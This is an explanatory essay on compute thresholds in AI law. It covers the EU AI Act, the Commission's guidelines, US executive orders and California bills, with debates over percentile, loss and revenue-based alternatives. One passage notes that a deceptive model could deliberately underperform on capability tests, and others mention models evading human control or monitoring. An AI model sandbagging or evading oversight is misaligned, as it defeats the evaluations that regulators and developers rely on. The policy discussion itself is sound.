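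Heim and Koessler reply that most AI rules should not depend on training compute. Discrimination in hiring, for example, depends on how an employer uses a system, and the AI Act regulates such uses separately. The Act also imposes copyright and documentation duties for general-purpose models of any size. Transformer likewise supports thresholds only for dangers that models do not yet pose but may soon, such as real help with building a biological weapon, and says they are poorly suited to problems like racial bias or sexual images made without consent. This answers the claim that present harms go unregulated, at least in Europe. The worry about staff is harder to dismiss, because reviewing reports on frontier models leaves officials less time to investigate hiring tools.

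In 2024 critics complained that the thresholds covered almost nothing. That part of the objection is now outdated, and critics complain instead that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would cover too much. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said on 30 November 2026 that a proposed American threshold at that level would burden smaller developers, and he put the leading models at roughly 10^27.

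### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler think Hooker is criticizing thresholds for failing at something they should not be used for. In their scheme, compute is used only to identify the models that deserve a closer look. Regulators and developers then test what those models can do, and the results determine which safeguards are necessary. A crude measure can justify an inexpensive duty such as notification, but expensive or permanent duties need a better measure. Developers may have to take some precautions before the results are in, such as protecting the model from theft, but should be able to drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

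Compute suits this limited role partly for the reasons Anderljung and colleagues gave in 2023. Developers can estimate it in advance, and a high threshold exempts developers with little money. Heim and Koessler add that cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the model or its data, and that it is hard to game because, with a given training method, a developer that cuts its compute gets a weaker model. Pistillo and colleagues make a similar case. Only two models had exceeded 10^23 operations by 2017, but more than 200 had by the time they wrote, so a threshold at that level would already have given regulators a heavy workload. They also suggest several thresholds with increasing duties, which would make the exact position of each less important.

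The alternatives measure risk more directly but are worse as filters. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. It is also difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability, because a developer could make the model underperform on purpose, or a deceptive model could do so itself. Transformer adds that if a law required dangerous-capability tests for every new model, developers would have to pay for thousands of evaluations of models that almost certainly pose no such risk, and start-ups would suffer most.

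The executive order fits this scheme well, since it required little more than reports. Heim and Koessler admit that the AI Act's duties to reduce risks and secure the model may appear to go too far, and hope that the codes of practice under the Act will tie particular safeguards to test results. SB 1047, which they do not assess, fits worst, because it required safeguards before training, and good test results would not have removed that requirement.

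### Whether Hooker described the laws correctly

Heim and Koessler also accuse Hooker of describing the existing rules inaccurately. They have a good case on the AI Act. She treats the thresholds as hard-coded and warns against using compute alone, but under the Act providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models and change the threshold. Hooker says the laws give no guidance on adding up compute across stages of training, but Recital 111 of the Act, an explanatory passage, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total.

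Hooker's charge is only partly fair to the executive order. Compute alone did trigger the reporting duty for models, as she says, but the figures were provisional and the order called for regular updates. She asks governments to state which risks they have in mind, and the order named weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and models that evade human control. However, it never explained why any of these risks should begin at 10^26, and on this point her criticism is accurate for both texts.

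California's SB 53, which came after Hooker's critique, matches her description best. Its basic duties depend on compute alone, and only the Legislature can change the threshold. Those duties are light, though, so by Heim and Koessler's standard a rigid threshold does less damage there than it would have done in SB 1047.

### A threshold that moves with the field

Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a ranking. Each year, regulators would give extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index that combines compute with other measures, such as benchmarks for biological risk and a test of general performance. They could rank specialised models separately from general ones. She argues that the threshold would adjust automatically, and that regulators would have a predictable number of models to examine, including some already in use. Cohere's version relies on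 regularly updated benchmarks for capability, safety or risk.

The complaint about fixed numbers has some merit. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the yearly increase growing. But a percentile threshold depends on which models are ranked, and Hooker doesn't define that group precisely. The top 5 to 10 per cent of the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues studied would be about 40 to 80 models. If regulators ranked only the 122 of those models from ten major developers, the figure would be 6 to 12. If they ranked every fine-tuned copy published online, it could be thousands.

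A percentile threshold also fixes the share of models under scrutiny, so their number is less predictable than Hooker suggests. If regulators examine the top 5 per cent of 100 models, they examine five. If hobbyists then release another 100 weak models, the top 5 per cent becomes ten, and five more developers acquire duties although their models have not changed. A high rank is also weak evidence of danger. The top 5 per cent would face scrutiny even if every model were harmless, and if a third of all models were dangerous, most of the dangerous ones would not be examined.

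The bigger difficulty is that a developer can't know its model's rank before training, because the rank depends on benchmark results that don't exist yet and on models that competitors haven't released. The developer therefore couldn't tell whether to notify a regulator or protect the training run from theft. Regulators would also need benchmark results for every model in the population to rank them, which brings back much of the testing that a filter is supposed to avoid.

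Hooker mentions that the US government adjusts a dollar threshold in consumer credit law every year in line with prices, which suggests a way around some of these problems. Lenders can look up that figure before they make a loan, and a regulator could likewise publish a compute threshold each January, based on the previous year's models. Heim and Koessler mention a related option, a threshold set at one tenth of the compute used for the largest existing model. Developers could plan around either rule if someone knew how much compute the largest models had used. But both rules would still use compute as the sole measure, which is what Hooker most wanted to avoid.

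## How a fixed threshold ages and how it could be updated

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Developers train larger models every year, so more models exceed 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it.

At the rates given earlier, these two corrections lead to very different thresholds. The largest models' training compute grows about fourfold a year, and better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Over the three years since EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, compute grows by a factor of 4^3 = 64, and the algorithmic gains are equivalent to a factor of 2^4 = 16. The threshold would have to rise to about 6 × 10^26 to keep its position relative to the largest models, or fall to about 6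 × 10^23 to keep covering the same level of capability. Both rates are rough, but the results differ by a factor of a thousand, so the Commission can't sensibly update the threshold until it decides whether to track the largest models or a fixed level of capability.

### More models above the threshold

Epoch AI counted 11 models above 10^23 operations in 2020 and 81 by 2024. Pistillo and colleagues put the number at more than 200, so the count evidently depends a good deal on the dataset. Counting is harder above 10^25, where developers rarely publish their compute. Epoch AI looked for candidates by searching benchmark rankings for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed 10^25. This search will turn up more models below 10^25 each year, because smaller models keep reaching those scores.

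In February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the executive order with the 10^26 threshold, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which was among the first models that outside estimates put above that level. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

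Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, faster chips and longer training runs, and Erben and colleagues report that the number of chips now contributes most. As computation gets cheaper, developers with less money can also reach a fixed threshold. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, which is a small sum for a company that has to evaluate its model and manage systemic risks.

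### The same capability for less compute

The compute needed for a particular skill can fall quickly, as results on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K show. According to Erben and colleagues, a model once needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80 per cent of the questions correctly. Researchers later raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 per cent by fine-tuning it on high-quality synthetic data (data generated by other models), using only about 2 per cent of the original compute. Such small models still seem less flexible than large ones across different subjects, so this is weaker evidence about general capability.

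Lowering the threshold as smaller models become more capable would soon become unworkable. Epoch AI found that it takes less than a year for frontier capabilities to reach models that can run on a personal computer. A threshold low enough to cover those models would apply to very many developers and would come too late to stop the capabilities from spreading.

Progress in pre-training may also have sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

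Under the usual scaling law, steady growth in compute should make loss fall more and more slowly. The acceleration therefore suggests that OpenAI increased its compute much faster than before, found better methods, or did both. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, suggests less dramatically that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and then applied two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused compute within a few months. If so, part of the jump will not recur.

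The data also come from a single company and a small test sample. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. If better methods explain much of the fall, a compute threshold will miss that part of the progress, because the count of operations doesn't change when the method improves.

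### Capability from post-training and inference

OpenAI's models improved a great deal between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, but Mowshowitz points out that the two have similar pre-training losses. He concludes that nearly all the progress came from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

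Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI's data with figures of his own. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a capability index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
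| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 clearly has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at about the same loss.

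A newer, more capable model can even use less training compute than an older one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was concentrating on post-training. Each earlier GPT model had been about a hundred times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 pre-training operations to continue that trend. Epoch AI expected the decrease to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. David Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 for the leading models of November 2026 is consistent with that forecast.

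Epoch AI's comparison covers only each model's final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 if experiments are included, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. None of the legal thresholds counts such exploratory experiments.

Inference compute poses a separate problem because much of it is used after release. A reasoning model may give a better answer when a user lets it work longer, even though its training compute hasn't changed. Two models with the same training compute can therefore perform differently on a hard task, depending on how much inference compute their users give them. A regulator would have to test them with large amounts of inference compute to find out what they can achieve.

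### What belongs in the count

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that developers fine-tune a model so often that remeasuring its compute each time would be impractical. Fine-tuning also usually used about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14 per cent among the large models that they knew of. Yet they acknowledged that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Their advice made compute easier to count but left out capability gains that require little compute.

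The 1 per cent figure soon became a poor guide. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20 per cent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would stay below the European threshold if post-training added 1 per cent, but would exceed it, at 1.1 × 10^25, if post-training made up a fifth of the total. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, wrote in 2025 that they would probably not have foreseen this shift a year earlier.

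A study for the Joint Research Centre proposes counting all computation that contributes directly to updating the final model's parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies. It also counts computation that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, counting only the learning step would include less than 0.2 per cent of the computation, because the system used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it.

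Erben and colleagues would let developers leave smaller items out of detailed tracking if these came to less than 20 per cent of the total. They would also require developers to make both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate and take the geometric mean of the two. If one method gave 0.8 × 10^25 and the other 1.2 × 10^25, the result would be 0.98 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

### The Commission's guidelines

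In July 2025 the European Commission set out how it would apply the AI Act in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The Commission's guidelines build on Recital 111. As a general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This is broader than the Joint Research Centre proposal, which would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. The Commission wants providers to count the compute used to generate any synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including data they discard. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all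 100.

The annex also lists things a provider may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming
- research that improves the model only through lessons people learn from it
- training a parent model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning

Erben and colleagues warn that any such definition gives developers an incentive to favour training methods that the count leaves out.

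Providers may choose either way of estimating compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider could therefore honestly estimate 0.8 × 10^25 when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25. The annex also tells providers to count every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision, which is simple but does not address Hooker's objection to equal weighting.

A lower figure helps to determine which models count as general-purpose. The Commission's indicator is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this level because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The indicator has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe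 speech is not general-purpose.

The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The Commission tied the cutoff to the original compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It expects few modifications to exceed the cutoff at present.

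The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that the one-third rule applies only to these downstream companies. When the original provider trains its model further, it still counts as the same model, and the provider must keep tracking its total training compute after release. A model that starts below 10^25 can therefore exceed it later through repeated post-training.

### Whether to raise the European threshold

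Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. There are reasons to raise the number even while algorithms improve. Regulators have limited staff to assess models, and society may adapt, making a once dangerous capability less of a threat when defenders have it too.

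This advice comes from outside experts, and the Joint Research Centre states that it does not represent the Commission's position. On its own, the remedy would also be short-lived, because the median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, at least four times the number that Erben and colleagues want regulators to examine. They propose that officials review twice a year how many models the threshold covers, what recent models can do, and how much efficiency has improved. Efficiency gains are hard to measure because this requires expensive experiments that change one part of the training method at a time.

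The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25. From 2 August 2026, the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking the rules.

The guidelines give providers some relief because the Commission interprets "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models at the time of notification. A provider can therefore try to rebut the presumption by using actual benchmark results or forecasts based on scaling to show that its model is well behind them. If leading models are now trained with around 10^27 operations, the provider of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 has a plausible case. It can't rely on its safeguards, however, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

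Updating the rule through rebuttals is slow, because the Commission has to decide each case separately and the provider's duties continue while it does so. It also fits poorly with the Act's wording, which allows a rebuttal only "exceptionally". If dozens of ordinary models exceed 10^25 FLOP, successful rebuttals could become routine. Raising the threshold would be simpler, and the Commission could still designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

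### What a developer can know before training

Developers need to know before training begins whether they will have duties under any replacement threshold. If the threshold is one tenth of the largest model's compute, they can know this only if someone publishes the largest model's compute. Erben and colleagues also suggest a threshold based on the overall growth trend. This is easier to plan around, because a regulator can announce next year's figure in advance and one unusually large run won't change it much. Either version would end scrutiny of some models as frontier compute grew, even if those models were as dangerous as before.

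Capability tests, such as the classified benchmarking under Executive Order 14409, do worst here because they need a trained model. The Commission's guidelines allow developers to forecast benchmark results, but forecasts for particular dangerous skills are unreliable. "Effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms, would track capability more closely, but Heim and Koessler consider it much harder to measure.

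Rules for companies are the easiest to apply in advance. California's SB 53 identifies large developers by the previous year's revenue, which a developer already knows. A test based on research spending could also count experiments that model thresholds ignore, and Epoch AI reports that these used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. But a regulator can learn little about any one model from the company's size, and a revenue test misses a well-funded start-up that has not yet sold anything.

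The newest candidate measure is loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI developers use perplexity, which is equivalent to loss, as a shared measure. He calls for "common limits", as quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki is proposing an industry standard, though a law could use the same measure.

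Developers can forecast loss from smaller training runs, so they could often tell in advance whether a planned model would cross a loss limit. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit would also reflect better pre-training algorithms. But developers can't yet compare their loss figures, because they use different test data and split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which makes their loss per token look lower.

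Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. He argues that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, as the scores of GPT-4o and o3 show, and that developers could shift the number by changing how they train or evaluate a model. He also argues that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer can't measure any of these in a model it hasn't trained.
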